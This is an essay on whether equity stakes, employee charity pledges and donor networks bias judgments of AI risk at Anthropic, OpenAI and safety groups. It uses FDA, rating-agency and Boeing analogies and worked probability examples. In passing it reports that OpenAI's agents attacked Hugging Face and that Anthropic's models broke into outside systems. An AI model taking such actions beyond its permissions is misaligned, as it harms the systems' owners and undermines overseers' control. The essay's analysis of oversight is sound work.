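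About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a separate programme for employees. For every share they pledge, the company adds three if they joined early or one if they joined later. Early staff could reportedly pledge up to half of their equity and later staff up to a quarter. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that the company's matches would add about $53 billion, at $95 a share. Those figures imply an average match of 2.3 to one, so roughly two thirds of the pledged stock must come from staff who get the three-to-one match.

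At $95 a share, the options and stock units that Anthropic disclosed would be worth about $260 billion, so employees' pledges come to around 9% of the total and about 23% of what had probably vested. Both percentages are rough. Many employees are generous by ordinary standards, but as a group they have not pledged most of their money.

The company's own vehicle, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, is a wholly owned subsidiary that received 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 listing price, so the first addition could come at $124.50, when 2% of the company would be worth about $42 billion. Anthropic contrasts this with the awards other companies give their executives. "We are instead directing that equity to the public benefit," it said, according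 to Qazinform's *Anthropic pledges shares for public good*.

The arrangement still has much the same form as an executive's performance award, but with different beneficiaries. A board member who cares about the fund has a reason to want the price above $124.50. Anthropic has promised more detail on how the fund will be governed, and it says none of the fund's equity will go to lobbying or political donations. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, told the Associated Press that he was hopeful but wouldn't get excited "until I see some evidence", according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*.

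Altogether, roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares are meant for public purposes, according to The Straits Times (*Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*). Each $1 rise in the share price adds about $3 billion to what charities and other recipients might get.

### How a pledge changes an incentive

Suppose a long-serving employee has a $40 million stake. She pledges half, and the company matches it three to one. She keeps $20 million, and her chosen causes get $80 million. If the share price then falls by 10%, she loses $2 million and her causes lose $8 million.

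| Arrangement | She keeps | Her causes get | Her loss if the price falls 10% | Her causes' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | $40 million | $0 | $4 million | $0 |
| Half pledged, no match | $20 million | $20 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Half pledged, one-to-one match | $20 million | $40 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| Half pledged, three-to-one match | $20 million | $80 million | $2 million | $8 million |

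The pledge halves her selfish reason for wanting the company to succeed and gives her an unselfish one. To see which is bigger, let *v* be the value she puts on a dollar for her causes, compared with a dollar of her own. With a match of *m* to one, each dollar she pledges costs her $1 and brings her causes 1 + *m* dollars, so pledging is worthwhile to her only if

*v*(1 + *m*) ≥ 1.

With a three-to-one match, *v* has to be at least 25 cents. Before the pledge, a 10% fall in the share price cost her $4 million. Now it costs her the equivalent of $2 million + *v* × $8 million, which is at least as much if *v* is 25 cents or more. So if she pledged because she cares about the causes, she has at least as much reason as before to want a high share price. If she pledged to fit in with her colleagues or for the tax deduction, the pledge probably did weaken the pull of her equity.

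An unselfish interest in the share price may also be harder to notice. In experiments by Scott Wiltermuth, published in 2011 as *Cheating More When the Spoils Are Split*, people were more likely to overstate their results, and saw doing so as less unethical, when they split the gains with a stranger than when they kept everything. An employee who would be ashamed to put her own profit ahead of properly scrutinizing a model might feel less ashamed if most of the profit bought malaria nets.

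A serious defense of the donors is that someone who values a stranger's dollar at 25 cents should also count the strangers her company might kill. By the standard figure for the value of a life, an extra one-in-a-million chance of human extinction does about $114 billion of harm. A quarter of that is $28 billion, far more than any employee's shares and gifts combined, so she would have a strong reason to judge extinction risk carefully. If her concern for strangers were that consistent, it would protect her judgment better than any rule on shareholding, but people rarely apply it so evenly. She could also reason that her gifts will pay for safety research, and the same concern would then give her a reason to keep the share price up.

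An employee's financial link to the company ends when someone sells the shares. If she moves stock into a donor-advised fund, an account that holds money for later gifts to charity, she can't take it back, but the amount her causes receive still depends on the share price until the fund sells. Until Anthropic's lockup ends, most of the money its employees own or have set aside for charity stays invested in the company whose models they judge.

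### Can a good deed license a bad one?

Psychologists have proposed that doing something good can make people feel entitled to behave worse afterward, an effect called moral licensing. In the study that started much of this research, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller (2001) gave people a chance to show they weren't prejudiced, and those people were then more willing to express a preference that could look prejudiced. By analogy, a founder who has promised away $16 billion might feel less need to examine his motives for a launch.

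The licensing effect has a poor replication record. In 2014, Irene Blanken and colleagues tried three times to reproduce another well-known licensing result and failed each time. The next year, Blanken, Niels van de Ven and Marcel Zeelenberg pooled 91 studies and found a modest average effect of about 0.3 standard deviations. The effect was larger in published studies than in unpublished ones, which often means that studies finding no effect were less likely to be published. When Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott reanalysed the pooled data in 2019, one correction for unpublished failures cut the effect to a little over half its size and another removed it.

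A field experiment by John List and Fatemeh Momeni is closer to Anthropic's matching programme. They hired people online for a short job and told some of them that the employer would give to charity. More of those workers shirked, especially when the employer framed the gift as made on their behalf. But shirking on a dull online task is very different from misjudging a dangerous model. Licensing is at most a minor worry about the pledges, and the calculation about the share price doesn't depend on it.

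### A chief executive without shares

Sam Altman's case offers a rough test of whether equity drives lab leaders to push ahead, because he has no direct equity in OpenAI. He told senators in 2023, "I'm doing this because I love it." If shares were the driver, OpenAI should have been noticeably more cautious than its rivals. Instead, under Altman, it released ChatGPT, dropped its cap on profits and committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power. Dario Amodei, who has nearly $20 billion in Anthropic stock, has raced to build the same kind of systems.

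A chief executive can evidently push to move fast without owning shares, whether for status, influence, curiosity or a belief that his own lab is the safest one to win. But Altman's case doesn't show that equity has no effect on others, because he was rich before OpenAI had anything to sell, his outside investments gain when the AI industry grows, and almost everyone who advises him owns OpenAI stock. A comparison of only two men mainly shows that a leader without shares would still have several other reasons to hurry.

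## Who accuses whom of being paid for their view of AI risk?

People who argue about AI risk often attribute their opponents' views to money. Safety advocates say lab leaders play down the danger to protect the value of their companies. Opponents of regulation say some labs exaggerate the danger to shut out rivals, and that safety advocates earn their living by raising alarm. The financial interests at issue range from a researcher's salary to stakes worth billions of dollars.

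### Playing the danger down

Anthropic attracts much of the criticism from safety advocates because it presents itself as the careful lab. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research Team, wrote when he left that its staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most" (The Decoder, *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*). An open letter in the week of the listing accused the company of a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of greater good" (Hindustan Times).

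*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful lab could also succeed commercially. Adler has an interest too, though a much smaller one, because he co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies and would have more work if labs adopted them.

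The charge about money is more specific against Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models. He is married to Daniela Amodei, whose stake was worth $19.8 billion at the listing. Karnofsky has argued for helping companies do more to reduce risk in ways that "don't slow them down". According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, critics see this as motivated reasoning. A policy that never slows a lab suits its shareholders, but he could still be right, because a company is more likely to keep a promise that requires little sacrifice. Readers can judge that argument without considering his marriage.

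### Baptists and bootleggers

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the best-known version of the opposite charge in a June 2023 essay. He borrowed an idea from economists that Prohibition in the United States had two kinds of supporters: Baptists, who backed it on principle, and bootleggers, who backed it because it put their legal competitors out of business. In Andreessen's account, the Baptists of AI sincerely fear it, while the bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that would protect them from startups and free software.

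Andreessen also argued that some of the apparent Baptists are bootleggers, because universities, think tanks and activist groups pay them to attack AI. He wrote of professional AI risk researchers, "They are paid to be doomers, and their statements should be processed appropriately."

Andreessen's firm had led a $150 million investment in the chatbot company Character.AI three months earlier, so he had a financial reason to oppose new rules. The critic at Disconnect noted that the firm had also been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from the venture investor Point Nine, objected that Andreessen psychoanalysed people who raised concerns instead of addressing what they said.

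Andreessen concedes in the essay that it "isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives". He also argues that AI is not alive and so has no goals and cannot want to kill anyone, and whether that argument is correct does not depend on what anyone earns.

In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying". He thought their warnings would help people who wanted to ban open research on AI. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of what LeCun had said. Meta was giving away the files needed to run its models, so restrictions on open models would have hurt LeCun's employer.

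### David Sacks and regulatory capture

In October 2025, Jack Clark of Anthropic published an essay that called AI "a real and mysterious creature". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI and crypto czar, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when companies shape rules to serve themselves instead of the public. Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

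The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that Amodei rebutted the claim and that Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and an AI investor, defended the company.

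Whether Sacks's charge holds depends on which companies a law burdens. If a safety law cost every developer $5 million a year, that would be 10% of revenue for a startup earning $50 million but 0.01% for a lab earning $50 billion, so the lab might welcome the law. But SB 53, the California law that Anthropic supported in 2025, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei cited this exemption for smaller companies and added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers. The law could still help Anthropic by requiring rivals to do what Anthropic already does, but it is poorly suited to driving out small companies.

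A year later, safety advocates were criticising Anthropic for trying to weaken state regulation. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the company's leaked draft of a federal bill "not clearly superior to passing nothing", because it would have overridden so much state law. A company that only wanted favourable rules might support state laws one year and a federal override the next, but so might a company that wanted one good national law, and only the terms of each bill can help distinguish the two.

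Sacks had financial interests in AI himself. In November 2025 The New York Times counted 708 technology investments in his financial disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. He had sold some holdings, and the White House had given him a waiver from section 208, the conflict-of-interest statute for federal employees. Sacks rejected the newspaper's account. The count doesn't show what the stakes were worth, and investors often label ordinary software companies "AI". But many of the companies he had invested in were the kind of startups he said he was protecting.

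Some observers think the warnings are sincere even if they are good for business. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concludes that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also quotes Liron Shapira, a safety commentator who agrees that Anthropic's employees are worried but accuses the company of "tractability washing", or making the problem look solvable. Shapira thinks Anthropic's involvement makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build AI.

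### Election money

Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards, according to Canelakes. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, among others, supports candidates who favour lighter regulation. HackerNoon's *Anthropic* says the committee has raised more than $125 million, while Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* put its funds at more than $50 million in April. The higher figure may include pledges.

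These totals overstate Anthropic's involvement in elections, at least in the spring. Many news outlets assumed that its first $20 million would pay for campaign advertising, but the company told Transformer it had barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections. By April the committees allied with Public First Action had disclosed $3.48 million in spending.

Employees don't always support their employer's side. Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that political donations by OpenAI's staff aligned with Anthropic's. Many of these donors presumably own OpenAI stock, so their shares did not determine their politics.

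### Who pays the safety advocates

The claim that safety groups depend on a few donors is well supported. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly directs the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who have given away more than $4 billion across all causes. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient funds Redwood Research, one of two groups OpenAI brought in after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists Coefficient grants totaling $34.6 million between March 2025 and October 2026. Transformer, whose reporting this section uses, also discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.

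The same donors have invested in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds research on the dangers of AI, led the company's first big funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

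Estimates of that stake differ widely. Forbes valued it at $500 million in November 2025. If Forbes used the share price from the funding round two months earlier, the stake would have been worth about $2.9 billion at the listing. Forbes later said the stake could be as much as 0.8% of the company, which would be worth about $12 billion. The couple no longer profit personally, but their foundation has more to give away when Anthropic's shares rise.

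The donors also have family and career ties to the company. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, which gave OpenAI's nonprofit $30 million in 2017. When Open Philanthropy announced the grant, it disclosed that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Joe Carlsmith, who led an Open Philanthropy team that investigated AI risk, describes his move to Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025).

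In September 2026, Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, alleged that these links form a scheme. He claimed that money from Moskovitz's Anthropic shares supports METR, a nonprofit that tests Anthropic's models, and pays for alarming journalism through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer. Protos covered the claim in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* without checking it. Moskovitz replied that the shares were in his foundation, with "no personal benefit", and Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said the shares had not gone to Coefficient. Tarbell says it doesn't let donors control its reporting.

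METR's website names more than a dozen funders and thanks "many others". Coefficient is not among those named, but the list includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely finances, and Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, who also invested in Anthropic in 2021. Bass's account therefore looks weak on Coefficient, but some of METR's money comes from early Anthropic investors, though that doesn't show that anyone has influenced METR's findings.

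Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, says Coefficient refuses to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". This is almost the reverse of Bass's accusation, since she says the money encourages moderation rather than alarm. Both could be partly right if donors prefer groups that call AI dangerous and Anthropic comparatively responsible. If so, the groups they fund would probably criticize Anthropic less harshly than OpenAI for the same conduct. Nobody is known to have tested this. A test would require reviewers to score incident reports without knowing which lab was involved.

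### What Anthropic's employees could change

Anthropic's staff have pledged billions of dollars in stock, and their gifts could soon exceed what safety groups now receive. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but a charity can own no shares and still hope for gifts from Anthropic's employees. Karnofsky has noted that staff "could be a major source of donations" for groups that might review the company's safety claims.

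A group hoping for a donation could soften its criticism without having received any money, just as the prospect of consulting work after a vote might influence an FDA adviser. Until the donors sell their Anthropic stock, a critical report that lowered its price would also shrink the gift.

Donors could also change the debate without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose five of ten equally sized safety groups want a pause in AI development. If employees' gifts triple the budgets and staff of the other five, the share of safety researchers working for pro-pause groups falls from half to a quarter. Transformer expects PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both sharp critics of the labs, to get little of the money.

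METR has tightened its rules in response. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from lab employees, except senior decision-makers, if such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses all donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. It still takes money from the Astralis Foundation and from pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy, and Transformer expects both to benefit from Anthropic employees' giving. If those funds mix donors' money and choose the recipients themselves, an employee's gift could reach METR without the employee directing it there.

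METR also depends on the labs for access, including large amounts of free computing. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access to its internal systems for a planned eight weeks. They can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The right to publish protects this review, but METR may still want future access.

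### When an interest is a reason for doubt

A speaker's financial interest matters most when listeners have to take the speaker's word for something. If Amodei says that the chance of catastrophe is 10% to 25%, or METR says that a model behaved well in private tests, most people can't check the claim. Listeners can examine a proof, a repeatable experiment or an argument about a bill's text for themselves, though the speaker's interest is still a good reason to look for evidence the speaker may have left out.

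A financial interest in a claim also doesn't make the opposite claim true. If Sacks is right and Anthropic would warn of catastrophe whether or not one was likely, its warnings are evidence of neither danger nor safety. And the truth need not lie halfway between the claims of two biased speakers.

Readers can ask three questions about everyone in the dispute: how large the person's financial interest is, which way it pushes, and what the person said about AI risk before having it.

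| Speaker | Size of the interest | Direction | View before the interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | $19.7 billion of Anthropic stock at the listing | Toward rules that hurt rivals more, and against a halt | Co-wrote a paper on AI accidents in 2016, five years before Anthropic |
| David Sacks | Hundreds of technology stakes of unknown value | Against most rules | Hard to separate, since he was already an investor |
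| Marc Andreessen | His firm's AI investments | Against most rules | Optimistic about technology long before 2023 |
| Moskovitz and Tuna | A foundation stake of perhaps $2.9 billion to $12 billion | Toward Anthropic's success | Funded work on AI risk about six years before investing |
| A researcher at a safety charity | A salary | Toward alarm in general, and away from offending donors | Varies |

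The strength of a person's financial interest in their view of AI risk depends on what they could earn elsewhere. When Andreessen writes of people "paid to be doomers," he overlooks that many safety researchers could earn far more at a lab, where their shares might be worth millions. But a policy specialist with no such offer might depend heavily on a modest salary.

The direction of a financial incentive has to be judged separately for each claim. Anthropic stands to gain from a warning that free rival models are dangerous, so that warning needs independent evidence. Its admission that its own models had broken into outside systems could have scared away customers, so that admission deserves more trust, though the threat of lawsuits also gave the company a reason to be honest.

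A person's earlier views can rule out some accusations. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He can't have invented that fear to sell ChatGPT. But an old opinion doesn't prove that money has no influence now, because a financial interest can also stop someone from changing their mind. If Altman sounds more relaxed today, he may have learned something reassuring or grown used to the rewards of developing AI, and his 2015 essay doesn't show which.

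## How far does the evidence from other fields apply to AI developers?

Nobody has measured how much equity shifts judgments of risk at an AI lab, so any estimate has to come from another field. The most precise figure in medicine comes from the FDA's advisory committees, where members with a financial conflict were 1.14 times as likely to back a drug as members without one. In finance, S&P gave higher ratings after bond issuers began paying it. The table compares both settings with AI companies on six features that could strengthen or weaken the influence of money, and its last column gives only the direction of each effect, not its size.

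| Feature | Drug advisory committees | Rating agencies | AI companies | Bias at AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of stake | Usually modest; 2008 FDA guidance generally ruled out waivers above $50,000 | Fees go to the agency; analysts may not own what they rate | About $43 million on average at Anthropic's listing price | Likelier, by an unknown amount |
| Whose product | Another company's | Another company's | Their own | Likelier |
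| When errors show | Months or years | Often years | Hours or months for ordinary faults; too late for extinction | Likelier for extinction, less likely for ordinary faults |
| Who decides | The FDA | Investors, though some rules rely on ratings | The company, in the US | Likelier |
| Exposure to the harm | Slight | Slight | Shared with everyone in a catastrophe | Less likely, but probably not by much |
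| Agreement on measuring the risk | Strong, with planned trials and set outcomes | Partial, with default records but adjustable models | Weak | Likelier |

Disagreement about measurement may matter most, because it lets people read a result the way they would like. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri et al., 2024) pooled the medical literature on sponsored research. In randomised trials, the odds of a statistically significant result were 1.3 times as high when industry paid. In observational studies, where researchers have more choice about whom to compare and how, the odds were 22.4 times as high. A few unusual studies may account for a figure that large, but the direction matches the results for the forensic experts, who disagreed most on the more subjective of their two instruments.

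AI safety testing leaves evaluators at least as much choice as an observational study leaves researchers. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that evaluators use different threat models and scoring rules, and often don't write down what would count as a pass. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a dispute over when OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards applied only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability OpenAI had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics found the wording clear, but no independent body could settle the matter before release.

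Feedback can correct some of this bias, as it did in Google's prediction markets. Lab staff get similar feedback on whether a model leaks customers' data, but they can't find out whether a forecast of extinction was right in time to correct their judgment.

### Who has to prove what

A drug company must show the FDA that its drug works and is safe, so a drug with doubtful evidence stays off the market. For AI models, the government may instead have to prove the danger. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had circulated. To halt a training run, the commerce secretary would have to persuade a federal court that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work, and the order would lapse after 45 days. Wiblin criticizes the draft, but if his account is right, training would continue when the evidence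 was doubtful, and the company's own judgment would decide most borderline cases.

Other proposals would bring in outside judges earlier. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five such verifiers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would usually choose and pay the verifiers, as bond sellers chose and paid the rating agencies before 2008. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that an insurer loses money if it underrates the danger. Insurance should work for hacking or data leaks, but for the largest disasters it has the same flaw as equity, since an insurer can't lose more than it has.

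*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that AI companies can't credibly evaluate their own products, for the same reasons that firms can't audit their own accounts or approve their own drugs. The history of auditing supports this and also shows how an outside auditor can fail. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting, so the auditor was checking work it had helped design.

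These analogies concern who chooses and pays the judge, so they would apply even to a lab whose staff owned no shares. They support the use of independent auditors more strongly than they support the claim that equity biases engineers. *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings* (2026) also notes that firms still pay the agencies that rate them, despite years of concern about inflated ratings, so exposing a conflict of interest doesn't necessarily end it.

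Boeing may be a closer match for an AI lab than either a drug committee or a rating agency. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that the US aviation regulator delegated so much that Boeing certified 96% of the 737 MAX's parts itself. Some Boeing employees were supposed to act for the regulator while Boeing paid their salaries. In internal surveys, 39% perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported a safety concern. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

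Boeing's employees and their families presumably flew on its aircraft, and sharing that risk did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes. But the surveys covered managers and deadlines, not share prices. People also study the 737 MAX because it crashed, while commercial aviation as a whole has an excellent safety record, even though manufacturers do much of the checking.

### Evidence that the bias may be smaller

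Many of the people building AI say in public that it could kill everyone. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* collects their statements to rebut the idea that companies invented the danger. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or more. Dario Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% is no lower, and he was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

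Many lab leaders sound at least as worried about AI as academics do, which is evidence that owning shares doesn't greatly lower the risk estimates people state. The evidence is limited because people who go into AI out of fear may start with higher estimates, which money could then lower to the academics' level, and because the leaders who speak most about extinction are not a random sample of lab staff.

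Equity could also influence other judgments without changing someone's risk estimate. A person can sincerely put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and still be too ready to believe that the world is safer if his own lab builds the technology first. Surveys of extinction estimates would not detect that bias.

There is also some evidence that the effect of money does not grow in proportion to the amount. Barrios and colleagues asked economists and a representative sample of Americans how much they would trust an article on a profitable trading strategy after learning that a company using such strategies had paid the author. A consulting fee of $10,000 reduced trust by 37% on average, and a fee of $1 million, a hundred times as large, reduced it by 44%.

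These numbers measure readers' suspicions, not the authors' actual bias. They also depend on the researchers' choice to count a "serious" loss of trust as 50% and "somewhat" less trust as 20%. But studies of behaviour point the same way. Meals worth less than $20 were associated with more prescribing, and advisers on a flat fee leaned toward their clients about as much as those whose pay depended on the result. Larger or more frequent payments were associated with more prescribing, so the amount matters, but not proportionally.

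### Why nobody can multiply by the size of the stake

The average stake at Anthropic was 860 times the $50,000 above which the FDA generally refused waivers, but the effect of financial ties on committee votes can't be scaled up by the same factor. Suppose 60% of committee members without ties vote for a drug, and 68% of members with ties do. Multiplying that eight-point difference by 860 would give 6,880 percentage points, which is impossible because support can't exceed 100%.

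Extrapolating with odds avoids an impossible percentage, but the conclusion is still absurd. Going from 60% to 68% multiplies the odds of a yes vote by about 1.4. If every $50,000 multiplied the odds by that much, the average Anthropic employee would almost certainly call every model safe. Yet Evan Hubinger has publicly called the danger grave, and OpenAI's equity-holding staff cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

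The committee studies don't give an effect per dollar, so their results can't be scaled up to larger sums. Many of the ties they counted were consulting fees, and having a tie to one company rather than several seemed to matter. Part of the gap between doctors with and without ties may also come from companies hiring doctors who already liked their drugs. Scaling up the gap would inflate that part too, even though a larger payment can't change the opinion a doctor held before receiving it.

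Multiplication would also make bias rise and fall with the market. According to Weinberg, in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, an employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would on average have about $66 million once the options vested. Her judgment seems unlikely to have become 66 times as biased while she did the same job.

Applying the FDA evidence to AI developers could overstate or understate the effect of financial stakes. The effect may level off after the first few thousand dollars, or it may jump when a person's whole fortune depends on one answer. The FDA kept people with that much at stake off its committees, so the committees' votes can't show which happens.

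### Discounting a conflicted verdict

A reader can allow for a conflict of interest without knowing exactly how large it is. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured such rates for a lab or its auditors.

Suppose a reader thinks a new AI system is 80% likely to be safe. An independent judge says "safe" for 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. A conflicted judge is more generous and says it for 97% and 40%. If *s* and *d* are a judge's rates of saying "safe" for safe and unsafe systems, then after hearing "safe" the reader should believe that the system is safe with probability

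0.8*s* ÷ (0.8*s* + 0.2*d*).

It is easier to see with 1,000 systems, of which 800 are safe and 200 are unsafe.

| | Independent judge | Conflicted judge |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems that get "safe" | 760 | 776 |
| Unsafe systems that get "safe" | 40 | 80 |
| **Chance of safety after "safe"** | 760 ÷ 800 = 95% | 776 ÷ 856 = about 91% |
| Safe systems that get "unsafe" | 40 | 24 |
| Unsafe systems that get "unsafe" | 160 | 120 |
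| **Chance of danger after "unsafe"** | 160 ÷ 200 = 80% | 120 ÷ 144 = about 83% |

The conflicted judge's "safe" is still useful evidence, since it raises the reader's belief in safety from 80% to 91%. But the remaining chance of danger is more than 9%, nearly twice the 5% that remains after the independent judge's "safe."

The result depends heavily on how often the conflicted judge passes an unsafe system. If the rate is 70% instead of 40%, a "safe" verdict raises the probability that the system is safe to only 85%. If it is 97%, the judge says "safe" equally often whether or not the system is safe, so the verdict provides no evidence. In medicine or finance, researchers can estimate this rate from later side effects or defaults, but readers of a lab's safety report mostly have to guess it.

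### Statements against interest

A judgment of "unsafe" from someone with a conflict of interest is slightly stronger evidence than the same judgment from someone independent. It is a statement against interest, meaning the speaker could lose money or standing if people believe it. Someone in that position should want strong evidence before speaking, so a smaller share of their warnings should be mistaken.

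Lena, the invented engineer, uses a safety test that errs one time in five. She reruns it only when the result is alarming, and then reports the second result. Across the same 1,000 systems, a colleague who always reports the first result would raise 320 alarms, half of them false. Lena would raise 160, of which 32 are false. A system she flags therefore has an 80% chance of being unsafe, compared with 50% for one he flags, but she misses more unsafe systems than he does.

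Self-interest can also suppress alarms at random. A third engineer might believe every alarming result but, fearing for his job, keep a random half of them to himself. He would raise 80 true alarms and 80 false ones, so his alarm would be no more reliable than that of someone with nothing to lose. The model that Barrios and colleagues use treats bias similarly, as a fixed chance that an unwelcome result turns into a welcome one. If the independent judge above had a 25% chance of this, an "unsafe" verdict would still imply exactly an 80% chance of danger. The extra three points in the table come entirely from assuming that the conflicted judge has better reasons for the alarms that remain.

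Readers seem to give some credit for findings that go against a source's interests. In another of the Barrios scenarios, an article on ride-sharing used a company's private data. Trust fell by 27% if the findings favoured the industry and by 13% if they didn't. Trust may have fallen even in the second case because readers suspected that the company still had some control over the research.

*Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity* calls equity for safety staff an extreme conflict of interest and argues that labs should pay cash to those who must sound the alarm. One commenter gave the strongest argument they knew for shares, which is that colleagues may take an alarm more seriously when the person raising it stands to lose money by doing so. The commenter still favoured cash. Another replied that a company should act on a risk estimate according to rules set beforehand, regardless of how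 much its author stood to lose.

In the illustrative numbers, equity makes each alarm a little more credible but reduces the number of unsafe systems that set one off from 160 to 120. The objection that shares help would therefore hold only if the company were at least a third more likely to act on an alarm from a shareholder than on one from someone without shares.

Jacob Coxon has conceded that his OpenAI shares make his case harder to argue. But he would lose money if his warnings lowered OpenAI's value, so the shares arguably make his criticism of the company more credible. How much more depends on the size of his stake, which he hasn't disclosed. According to NDTV, Coxon also said he was unsure whether he had been right to leave and might go back to a lab.

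A promise to give up equity is weaker evidence than actually giving it up. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* quotes Drake Thomas, a safety employee at Anthropic, who wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of surviving. He may mean it, but his statement can't be tested because nobody can offer him that trade.

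### When the discount misleads

A warning deserves no extra weight if the speaker benefits from it. Suppose a lab warns about a cheaper rival's models and, because the warnings help its own sales, calls 90% of the unsafe models and 30% of the safe ones dangerous. If we again start from a 20% chance of danger, the lab's warning would raise it to only 43%. The motive is plausible, given a Mozilla estimate, cited by Tom's Hardware, that freely downloadable models had come within about four months of the leading closed American ones.

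Some warnings from AI developers harm one of their interests and serve another. The Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reports that experts thought the companies were using their warnings to win public favour and shape their own safety rules before going public. Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction also draws attention away from present dangers such as military use. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company had asked for regulation for years, and an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to that company's pause in training. The pause is better evidence of sincerity than the requests for regulation, because it delayed OpenAI's own products.

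Discounting a conflicted person's judgment can also mislead when that person knows more than others. According to a Fortune article (2026), most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies. Outsiders usually get limited access for a few weeks at most. Because companies grant this access voluntarily, testers "have to stay on their good side", said an expert quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

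Suppose an independent judge with poor access calls 90% of safe systems safe, but also 50% of unsafe ones. If this judge calls a system safe, the probability that it is safe rises to 88%, compared with 91% if the conflicted insider does. If the judge calls it unsafe, the probability that it is unsafe is 56%, compared with 83% for the insider. A reader who could hear only one of them should choose the insider. Hearing both is better, unless the independent judge relies on the lab's own data and repeats the lab's mistakes.

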